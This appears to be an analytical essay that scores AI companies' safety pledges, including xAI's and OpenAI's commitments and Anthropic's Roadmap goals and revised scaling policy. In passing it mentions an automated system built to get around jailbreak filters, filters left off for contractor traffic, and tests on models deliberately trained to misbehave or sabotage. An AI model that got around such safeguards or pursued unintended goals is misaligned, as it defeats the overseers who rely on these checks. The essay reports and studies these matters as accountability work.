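xAI (2025) published an eight-page document on 10 February 2025 with "DRAFT" printed across its pages. Where the thresholds should have been, it had placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)". It applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it covered nothing that xAI had released or was then building. xAI wrote that it planned to release an updated version within three months.

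That sentence was a new dated pledge, due on 10 May 2025. A second draft, with 20 February in its file name, repeated the three-month plan, so on a lenient reading xAI had until 20 May. Both dates passed without a new version. In July, xAI released Grok 4, and Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that it came with no account of its safety testing.

xAI published the full framework on 20 August 2025, just over three months after the date it had set itself and six months after the Seoul deadline. The company released its first model card, a short report on a model's abilities and safety tests, at about the same time.

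The three-month promise counts as kept late, because xAI had promised only an updated version and eventually released one. The Seoul promise is harder to score. The August framework replaced the placeholders with two limits. A model had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. xAI said it planned to add more limits. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the honesty test has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic risks it was supposed to limit. The framework had no numerical limit for cyberattacks. Instead, xAI relied on training its models to refuse criminal requests.

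Some of the language had also weakened. In the draft, xAI wrote that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm. In August it wrote that it "may" do so if it decided this was warranted. A scorer who only checks whether a framework was published would record the Seoul promise as kept late, while one who checks the contents could reasonably record it as narrowed.

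xAI's next version was more punctual. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish a framework and follow it, took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI dated its new framework 30 December 2025 and wrote that it complied with the law. By then xAI had a full framework to revise, which is easier than writing the first one, so the law can't take all the credit. Another version took effect on 30 June 2026.

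### Why The Midas Project counted fewer kept promises

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, announced that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the Seoul promise. That leaves six that had, fewer than the nine or ten that had published. The nonprofit gave six companies an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-minus.

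The two counts measure different things. Six companies fail both because they published nothing. The Midas Project also failed four that had published something, including xAI, whose draft had no real thresholds, and Meta, whose framework is listed as on time in the table above. The agreement supports this stricter approach. The companies had promised to publish a framework that showed how they were meeting a list of specific requirements, so a document with "safety framework" in the title would not be enough by itself.

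In METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks, nine set thresholds based on what a model can do, nine give conditions for halting a model's release, and eight give conditions for halting its development. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all three. Having all three is an imperfect test of the Seoul promise, since the agreement let companies base their thresholds on things other than a model's capabilities. The Midas Project also passed six companies, but not the same six, because it failed Meta. METR used later versions of some frameworks, which may explain part of the difference. It could also be that METR recorded whether an element was present, while The Midas Project judged whether it was good enough.

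Letter grades are a poor guide to whether companies kept their word, because they also reflect the grader's opinion of how ambitious a company was. A company can do everything it promised and still get a C for lack of ambition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) marked the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies had never promised to meet those criteria, so these scores are also a poor guide to whether they kept their word. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework combining the best parts of all twelve would score 54%, so most companies could have promised much more by using measures already in the others' frameworks.

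They concluded that many of the frameworks' commitments are too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them. A company can therefore meet the Seoul deadline by publishing a document whose promises nobody can score.

The signatories also agreed to follow their frameworks, but outsiders depend heavily on what the companies tell them to judge whether they do. In November 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute rated Anthropic's framework "substantially implemented" based on the company's own survey answers. It gave xAI's framework the same rating. In July 2026, after xAI had not answered the latest survey, the institute recorded xAI's framework as still in progress. Meta did answer, and its rating rose from unclear to substantially implemented. Both companies may have changed their practices, but the new ratings could also reflect what each did or didn't tell the institute.

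### Late and missing safety reports

The White House commitments included a promise to publish a report on every major new model within their scope, covering its safety evaluations, its limitations and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. This pledge is conditional because it is triggered by a model's release. It doesn't specify a deadline, but a report on whether a model is fit for release is most useful to the public when the model comes out.

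Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it its most capable model yet. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out that Google had not published a safety report for the model, in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google had told them a week earlier that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It published a model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch.

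The promise was about public releases, and people were already using the model, although Google had labelled the first release "experimental", which might suggest that the report was not yet due. Google kept the promise late if the report was due at launch, and kept it in full if the report could arrive at any time, but under that second reading a company could never be late. Google says it tested the model before the launch, but outsiders cannot easily check this, and the promised report was meant to provide the evidence.

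Nolan and Kahn also suggested that Google might have broken its Seoul promise to explain how outsiders help assess its models, because it did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government had tested this one. That seems too harsh, since the companies promised to explain how outsiders were involved "if at all", and did not promise to answer every journalist. Google's silence still left the public with neither a report nor any word of an independent test during the model's first weeks.

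Other companies had similar problems that year. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, weeks before publishing its report on the tool. Critics said that Meta's report on its Llama 4 models was short and lacked detail. xAI released Grok 4 without a report, but its case is slightly different because it never signed the White House commitments. In Seoul, however, it had affirmed a looser promise to report publicly on what its models could do and where they fell short.

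Google faced another complaint in February 2026. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google updated Gemini's "Deep Think" mode on 12 February, and that it scored 84.6% on one reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, the report was a week late, a shorter delay than in 2025. But Google's first answer would also have been wrong, and outsiders noticed the delay only because the test score had risen so much.

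## Safety goals with dates that AI companies set themselves

AI companies also choose the wording and dates of some safety goals themselves, and outsiders often cannot see the work. By contrast, two governments helped set the Seoul deadline, and anyone could check whether a company had published its framework. Anthropic's self-set goals are the easiest to track. Since February 2026 the company has listed them in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, with target dates, a log of changes and an archive of goals it has completed or given up.

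### How the Roadmap works

Anthropic created the Roadmap when it rewrote its safety framework in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the Roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments" but public goals on which the company will openly grade its own progress. The goals still count as dated pledges because they are testable.

Anthropic publishes dated safety goals mainly to get its own departments to coordinate. Many of the goals need work from departments with different managers, and the company hopes that a public date will act as a "forcing function". It also wants other AI developers to publish similar lists, and it wants policymakers and customers to know where safety practices are heading. The company reserves the right to change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken one merely because it failed to do the work.

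Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met each goal. It removes some details from the public version to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. The complete version goes to all full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Thousands of people could therefore notice a false claim, though employees would have to be willing to challenge the company.

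The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so the arrangement depends on trust. He still counted keeping up a Roadmap among the company's more important soft commitments. Outsiders may soon need to rely less on trust. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic did not say that METR would check the Roadmap's grades, but the team is better placed to do so than outsiders were before.

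### The goals that have ended

The first Roadmap had eight goals. Anthropic later replaced one of them with two specific projects and added two policy goals, which makes twelve in all, including the one replaced. Seven have ended, and the table scores them against the first date Anthropic gave for each. Most of the details come from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal and first date | What Anthropic promised | Revisions | What happened | Score |
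|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data retention, 1 April 2026 | Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data, then set a new goal or announce that there would be none | None | Finished the report on 29 March and announced on 5 May that there would be no new goal | Kept on time |
| Launch of "moonshot" security projects, 1 April 2026 | Choose and begin one to three ambitious projects, with further goals for each | None | Had begun two by 2 April | Kept on time |
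| Secure environment, 15 May 2026 | List what extreme security would require and make a first estimate of costs and timelines, as part of a small simulation | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security | Narrowed |
| Policy proposals, 1 July 2026 | Publish ambitious proposals for managing the industry's risks | None | Published a framework on 10 June | Kept on time |
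| Verification of model outputs, 30 September 2026 | Build a prototype that ties each output to a particular set of model weights | Renamed on completion | Built a prototype that runs on live systems | Kept on time |
| Alignment, 1 October 2026 | Check training data and test models against Claude's published constitution | Rule on updating the constitution changed in July | Retired on 19 October, with some parts done less fully than planned | Narrowed |
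| Automated red-teaming, 1 January 2027 | Find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all its outside testers together | None | Completed on 6 October 2026 | Kept on time |

The policy goal shows why the date of a log entry can mislead. Someone reading only the log would have scored the goal as kept late, because Anthropic declared it met on 8 July, a week after the deadline. But the company was referring to its Advanced AI Framework, which had come out on 10 June, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* shows. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework covers transparency, independent evaluation and giving governments the authority to block dangerous deployments.

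The two April goals were small. Anthropic set them on 19 February, less than six weeks before they were due, and said it was highly confident of finishing both. One required a report that outsiders can't read, and the other required the company to start something. The promised follow-up to the report was even easier to deliver, because Anthropic could simply announce that it had decided against a new goal. It explained that it was already working on data retention for some future models and did not need a public deadline to advance that work.

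The output-verification and red-teaming goals were more demanding, and they are the best evidence in Anthropic's favour. An attacker who got into Anthropic's systems could alter a model after training, to sabotage the company's work or use the model for their own purposes, so Anthropic wanted a way to check that an answer had come from the intended model weights. It built a prototype that does this on the systems that serve its models, and began attaching digital signatures to all its internal model traffic. The signatures have caught one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a research post on the method, so outsiders have at least something to examine.

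For the red-teaming goal, Anthropic promised to beat its own bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. It built an automated system and compared it with human submissions made between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The comparison used eight questions and three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons, for 24 pairings in total. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairings and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence in meeting this goal because it was a research problem, but met it 87 days early.

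However, the original goal covered filters for both chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic describes the comparison as covering only biological ones. Beating the best submission on each question is also slightly different from beating all the participants together, who might have found several different weaknesses. These are reasons to read the full results, which Anthropic plans to publish, but they don't seem strong enough to change the score.

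### Two goals that Anthropic narrowed

The secure-environment project was meant to show how Anthropic's staff would work under extreme security and how much it would slow them down. It would simulate isolated computer networks on a small scale, with a few controlled connections to them and matching physical security. The goal with a date was only to list the necessary components and make a first estimate of costs and timelines.

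Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic extended it by four and a half months. The company had moved the staff and money to a broader security goal that it thought would do more good sooner. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. These are good reasons, and Anthropic published them before the date passed, which most of the companies covered so far did not do.

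In October, Anthropic wrote that it had built prototype environments, measured how they affected productivity and made the inventory. It had not focused on the physical controls. "Narrowed" is the fairer score for this goal, because Anthropic treated those controls as part of it and claimed only to have "broadly achieved" it. A more lenient scorer could call the goal kept late, since the dated part never explicitly required the controls.

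For almost three months, the Roadmap mistakenly gave one of the new dates for this goal as 15 September, as Anthropic's May version shows. In July, Anthropic corrected the date to 30 September and recorded the correction. Without that record, an outsider could easily have thought the company had quietly given itself another two weeks.

As part of its alignment goal, Anthropic promised to keep the public version of Claude's constitution up to date. The constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude, its AI model, to behave. Anthropic also promised to check a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution and to test whether the finished models followed it. Those tests would draw on interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Anthropic would also try hard to find flaws in its own arguments that the models were safe, probably by testing its methods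 on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave.

Anthropic did much of this. It kept the constitution public and current, and it used interpretability evidence in all its recent reports on new models. It also tested its safety arguments with misbehaving models, though by its own account "not as extensively as we had intended". It checked the training data at first, but stopped routine checks because they had found nothing that other reviews missed. It then retired the goal instead of marking it complete.

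Anthropic did less of the check and less thorough testing than it had promised, though stopping a useless check may have been sensible, and a less candid company could have claimed success. In July, Anthropic had also given itself more time to publish changes to its constitution, which it called a clarification. The original wording gave it 90 days from an internal change to publish the new version. Under the revised wording, the 90 days begin when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the new version, which can be much later.

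Anthropic's stated confidence did not predict which parts of the goal would fall short. The company had only moderate confidence in the interpretability work, which it delivered, and high confidence in the rest of the testing, part of which it did less thoroughly than planned. One goal can't show whether Anthropic's confidence is generally reliable, but this result is a reason not to treat "high confidence" as a probability close to 100%.

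### How the success rate changes

The same seven goals produce very different success rates:

| Scoring rule | Goals kept | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accept revised dates and Anthropic's own verdicts | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Require full delivery by the first date | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Require full delivery by the first date, and count only goals whose date has passed | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Count every doubt about the date or wording against Anthropic | 1 of 7 | 14% |

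The third row leaves out red-teaming, which the company finished before its due date of January 2027. Two other goals with the same date are still open and might fail. Counting only the finished one would make the company look more reliable than it may turn out to be. The effect is small here, but it would be larger for a company with many unfinished goals.

The last row is too harsh to use as an estimate. The data-retention goal counts as failed there because its introduction promised new goals, even though the details allowed for none. The moonshot launch counts as failed because Anthropic confirmed only that it had happened "by" 2 April, a day after the deadline. Output verification counts as failed because Anthropic dropped the word "provable" from the project's name, and red-teaming because of the chemical weapons. Only the policy proposals count as met, and they are also the only completed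 goal that anyone can check entirely from public documents.

The second row is the fairest summary of what happened, but seven goals are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If they were a random sample of many similar goals, a standard 95% interval for the rate would run from about 36% to 92%. However, they weren't a random sample, and their difficulty varied widely.

### The goals still open

On 24 November 2026, the Anthropic Roadmap still listed five goals as open:

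- *15 December 2026:* publish a proposal on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent.
- *1 January 2027:* build a system that investigates, with little or no human help, people who misuse Anthropic's models for attacks such as espionage, starting with possible cyberattacks carried out through some of its products.
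- *1 January 2027:* keep central records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for theft, sabotage and other problems.
- *15 January 2027:* publish proposals for controlling the pace of AI development, or explain why not.
- *1 July 2027:* complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements.

Anthropic may already have done some of the work on the two policy goals. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a law that would cover both embedded evaluators and the pace of AI development. He called the proposal an early outline and did not present it as meeting either goal. Anthropic could still decide later that it does, much as in July it counted the June framework towards an earlier policy goal. A scorer should then check whether the essay, or anything published with it,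 covers the evaluators' funding, access and independence, as Anthropic promised.

The January policy goal is very hard to fail, since explaining why nothing was published would satisfy it. The two engineering goals due on 1 January will be more informative, but they are open to interpretation. They require "effective" investigations and "comprehensive" records, and Anthropic itself will judge whether it has met those standards. The July 2027 goal is similarly vague, because a "strong majority" could mean 60% of the improvements or 90%.

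### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made a much larger safety pledge on 5 July 2023. It announced a team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over the next four years. Computing power is expensive and every research team at an AI company wants more of it, so OpenAI was promising to give up something valuable. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

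Both men left OpenAI in May 2024, ten months into the four years, and the company broke up the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute.

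Those reports show that the team was short of computing power, but not that OpenAI had already broken the pledge. The announcement didn't say how the company would spread the 20% over four years, or exactly what it was 20% of. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023, for example, it could have meant to give the team 20,000 of them for the full four years, or 80,000 chip-years. It could also have meant a fifth of one year's use, or 20,000 chip-years, delivered at any time before July 2027.

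The pledge also became a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company bought more chips. If its stock of chips doubled every year, OpenAI would have 1.5 million chip-years to use over the four years. The larger reading of the pledge would then be about 5% of that total, and the smaller one just over 1%. The words "secured to date" limited the pledge to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, although "20%" sounded like a fifth of its future effort.

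Five US senators asked OpenAI in July 2024 whether it would honour the pledge. The company replied that it would, and that it had always intended the computing power for safety work across the company, not for one team. Sam Altman, its chief executive, repeated on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts throughout the company.

OpenAI has a point about the team, because it said in the 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute to superalignment. But it also described superalignment as additional to its existing work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer. "Safety efforts" could include that existing work and the routine testing OpenAI needs to do before selling a product. Altman's version may have promised more computing power, since he did not limit it to a share of what OpenAI had in 2023, but it was much less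 specific about the purpose.

The pledge is therefore scored as narrowed from August 2024, because OpenAI widened the range of work that could count towards it. Nobody can tell before July 2027 whether the company will deliver the amount it pledged, and even then outsiders would need to know how many chip-years it spent and on which projects. Anthropic's goals are easier to score, mostly because the company explains what it did for each one, whereas OpenAI's reply to the senators included no such explanation.

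### Media Manager

On 7 May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a planned tool for writers, artists and other owners of creative work to tell the company what they owned and whether it could use their work to train AI models. OpenAI said it aimed to have the tool in place "by 2025". Media Manager dealt with copyright rather than catastrophic risk, but like a safety pledge, it was meant to protect people outside the company.

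Creators could already ask OpenAI to remove individual images or block its software from collecting data from their websites. Neither option helps much when others have copied a work to sites its owner doesn't control. Media Manager was supposed to recognise copyrighted text, images, audio and video wherever they appeared, which would have been technically hard.

On 1 January 2025, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had not released the tool. A former employee said that it hadn't seemed to be a priority and that they didn't remember anyone working on it. OpenAI confirmed that a lawyer involved in the project had become a part-time consultant. It did not announce a new release date.

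OpenAI promised the tool "by 2025," which could mean before the year began or before it ended, and it missed both dates. "Dropped" is the better score, because a company that is still working on something normally offers a new date or some sign of progress, and OpenAI let a full year pass without releasing the tool. A lenient scorer could instead record a missed date with no final outcome, since OpenAI never formally withdrew the promise. The "dropped" score would need to change only if OpenAI delivered.

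### Whether safety goals slip more than products

AI companies also miss dates for features they expect people to want. In October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults in ChatGPT that December, a feature later called "adult mode". In December, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said she expected it in the first quarter of 2026 and that the company first wanted to get better at estimating users' ages. In early March 2026, OpenAI postponed it again without giving a date, saying other improvements mattered to more users. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely.

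On that evidence, adult mode counts as dropped, just like Media Manager, so OpenAI abandoned a popular commercial idea within six months of announcing it. It handled the two delays differently, though. Before the first date for adult mode passed, OpenAI gave the public a new date and a reason, but it gave neither to creators waiting for Media Manager. This may be partly because many customers and journalists were asking about adult mode, so silence would have been awkward.

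Adult mode is also an unusual product because the feature itself carried safety risks. If OpenAI released it before the company could reliably tell children from adults, children would see the material. OpenAI began introducing its age-estimation system in January 2026 but did not deliver adult mode, which depended on that system. An ordinary feature, such as a faster model or a new app, would be a better test of how reliably OpenAI meets its dates when safety isn't an obstacle.

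Anthropic has also delayed commercial work for safety reasons. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay counts in Anthropic's favour, but the report mentions no public date for the model, so the delay doesn't show that the company would miss a promised launch to finish a safety goal.

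These cases can't show that safety goals slip more often than products, since adult mode was chosen because it slipped. A fair test would take a complete set of announcements, such as every dated one a company made in a year, and compare safety goals with products of similar difficulty. Otherwise a company could look more committed to safety than to its products only because its safety goals were reports and its products were new models, which are harder to deliver on time.

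## AI safety rules triggered by dangerous capabilities

Unlike the goals on Anthropic's Roadmap, the most consequential promises in AI companies' safety frameworks have no dates. They are conditional pledges that take effect when a model becomes able to do something dangerous. To score one, an outsider has to work out whether the condition was met and what the company did in response.

### How a conditional pledge works

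The company tests each new model for a dangerous ability and compares the result with a threshold it set in advance. If the model crosses the threshold, the company must add a particular safeguard or hold the model back until the safeguard is ready.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. Williams and Freund say in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, that no company had published this kind of framework before. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. One threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons. A model that crossed it needed the ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous answers and stronger security for the model's weights.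 Anthropic promised to stop if it did not have those protections ready.

A pledge like this can give way in four places without the company missing a date:

- *The test:* the company tests too late or too weakly to find the ability.
- *The threshold:* the company reads an unclear threshold in the way that costs it least.
- *The scope:* the company decides that the rule doesn't cover a particular model or group of users.
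- *The rule:* the company rewrites the pledge before it falls due.

A company can fall short of such rules without acting in bad faith. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under its safety policy, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

Anthropic had promised to do extra work on the risk of a model pursuing the wrong goals once a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. By February 2026 it had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. That was a sensible response to an unclear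 result, but it also means that the threshold no longer had much effect on what Anthropic did.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known conditional pledge in AI in 2023. In the wording quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, it promised to stop training more powerful models, or hold back their release, if its progress in building them outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

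Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to delaying its work in only two situations. In one, Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

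Anthropic still promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections regardless of what other companies do. Some of the tougher safeguards, including security good enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the default. Anthropic used to promise a high level of protection that it could lower if competitors did not match it. It now promises a lower level, which it will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

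Anthropic's promise to pause counts as dropped, though it could reasonably be recorded as narrowed if the two remaining situations are treated as a smaller version of it. As far as outsiders can tell, the conditions for pausing never arose in the two and a half years the promise lasted, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept it.

### Why Anthropic gave it up

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If Anthropic stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

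Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, also described "an enormous amount of pressure" under the old policy to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, Gallagher reports. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. The policy would then have required protection against state-backed attackers, which Karnofsky saw no way to build in time without pausing, possibly for years. He argued that the people judging whether a model had crossed a threshold therefore knew that finding it had would do the company great damage. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

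Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else. Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after paying for a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company could spend years in that position, and if it paused for that long, he expected competitors to see an opportunity rather than a warning.

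His point about pressure deserves a lot of weight because it is awkward for a company to admit. It also applies to any developer that tests its own models against a threshold with burdensome consequences. But the pressure came from both the burden of crossing the threshold and Anthropic deciding for itself whether a model had crossed it. Anthropic removed most of the burden. It could instead have let outsiders decide, although it argued that no well-established organisations yet did that kind of review.

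### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Karnofsky responds to the charge of promise-breaking by saying that the policy always allowed revision. Anthropic had said from the start that it would update the document, and the text included an exception for reckless competitors. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version limited this exception to an "extreme emergency". The second version widened it, saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent ones. If it did, it would make the case to the US government for regulation.

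However, Anthropic relied on its general right to rewrite the policy rather than on that exception. A rewrite needed only the approval of its board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others continued without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and it took a year, which he offers as evidence that the company could not revise the policy whenever it liked.

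Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic had the right to change the document, and thinks announcing the change early was much better than quietly breaking the promise later. He objects because people outside the company trusted the promise when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it, and some of its staff had encouraged that trust. One researcher, Evan Hubinger, told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

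Hubinger replied that he had only been describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. But another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded that much of the original text and many staff statements had made the commitments sound far firmer than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. His concession suggests that careless reading does not fully explain the misunderstanding.

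Mowshowitz also argues that public anger was the only thing enforcing the promise. Karnofsky had complained that people treated any loosening of the policy as dishonourable, and gave this as a reason to avoid rigid commitments. If companies respond to the anger by promising less, outsiders lose the only penalty they had. Mowshowitz thinks the policy is now only a statement of what Anthropic intends to do.

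Williams and Freund are more favourable, though they say their first reaction was "rather negative". They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the Roadmap and regular Risk Report that Anthropic added. In the Risk Report, Anthropic has to assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it is carrying on. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause was likely. They compare three options: actually pausing and falling behind, keeping the promise and then using the exception, or dropping the promise openly. They prefer the last, but think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

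Mowshowitz and GovAI's researchers agree that Anthropic probably wasn't going to pause under the old policy, and that it was right to say so. They disagree about how much damage the original promise did by sounding firmer than it was. Karnofsky may well be right about the merits of the new policy, but a forecaster in 2024 who took the pause promise at face value would still have been wrong.

### The safeguards Anthropic did introduce

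Anthropic acted on one of its thresholds in May 2025, when it introduced the ASL-3 protections without waiting for proof that a model had crossed that threshold. Karnofsky thinks the policy made Anthropic's filters harder to get around. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared, public target.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic slightly reduced the target by excluding more kinds of insider from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The previous text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk, because the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made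 the change earlier in the same month that the standard took effect.

The filters also had an eleven-month gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not cover the systems through which outside contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models, as the company disclosed in August 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). Roughly 50,000 people had access to these systems. Anthropic later used one of its models to search all their conversations, and the search flagged 62 as high risk, excluding its own teams' work and deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

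Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. In February 2026 it nevertheless changed its assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low", and said it now thought similar undiscovered problems were more likely. The old policy allowed lighter protection for trusted users only if Anthropic used access controls and monitoring instead, and it was not monitoring this traffic.

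The ASL-3 pledge therefore scores as narrowed, because Anthropic reduced the security standard before delivering it and left some users uncovered afterwards. Anthropic still delivered substantial protections, and a scorer who asked only whether it had introduced them when it said it would could record the pledge as kept. Outsiders could not have found the gap in coverage themselves. Anthropic looked for it and published the result, which a company more worried about its score might not have done.

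### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic has also continued to rewrite its thresholds under the new policy. One threshold in version 3.0 covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make novel chemical or biological weapons. Since May 2026, it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a project would need. In August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic reported that its models did not meet the new threshold but might give the relevant groups significant help. That help might have been enough to meet the old threshold.

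Anthropic said that the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about. There is some reason to believe this. Crossing the old threshold would not have forced a pause, and Anthropic would mainly have had to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers. It therefore had less to gain from changing the threshold than it would have had under the 2023 policy. Still, an outsider can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold because it learned more about the risk or because the threshold was inconvenient.

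In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The earlier wording didn't make clear whether the threshold would be met if AI tools made research much faster but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed steady. Anthropic decided it would not, because the threshold was meant to identify progress that was becoming self-reinforcing. That reading is defensible, but it means AI could contribute a great deal to research without crossing the threshold.

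### Three disputes over whether a rule applied

Gallagher reports findings by The Midas Project, the nonprofit that also graded companies on the Seoul promise. Besides Anthropic's revision, the article covers disputes with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each of these three companies left its rule in place and argued that it had complied.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework was ambiguous,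 and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods.

Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Even if OpenAI's reading is what the company originally meant, it made the safeguards depend on a test that did not yet exist, because OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure whether a model could work independently for long periods. A model could therefore have that ability without triggering the safeguards.

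Google's dispute was about testing. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The jump in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning score after the February 2026 update looks like a material increase, although the reasoning test did not measure danger. If Google ran additional evaluations before the launch, as it eventually told The Midas Project, it may have kept this commitment, which does not necessarily require publishing the results immediately. But the public had only Google's word that it had run them.

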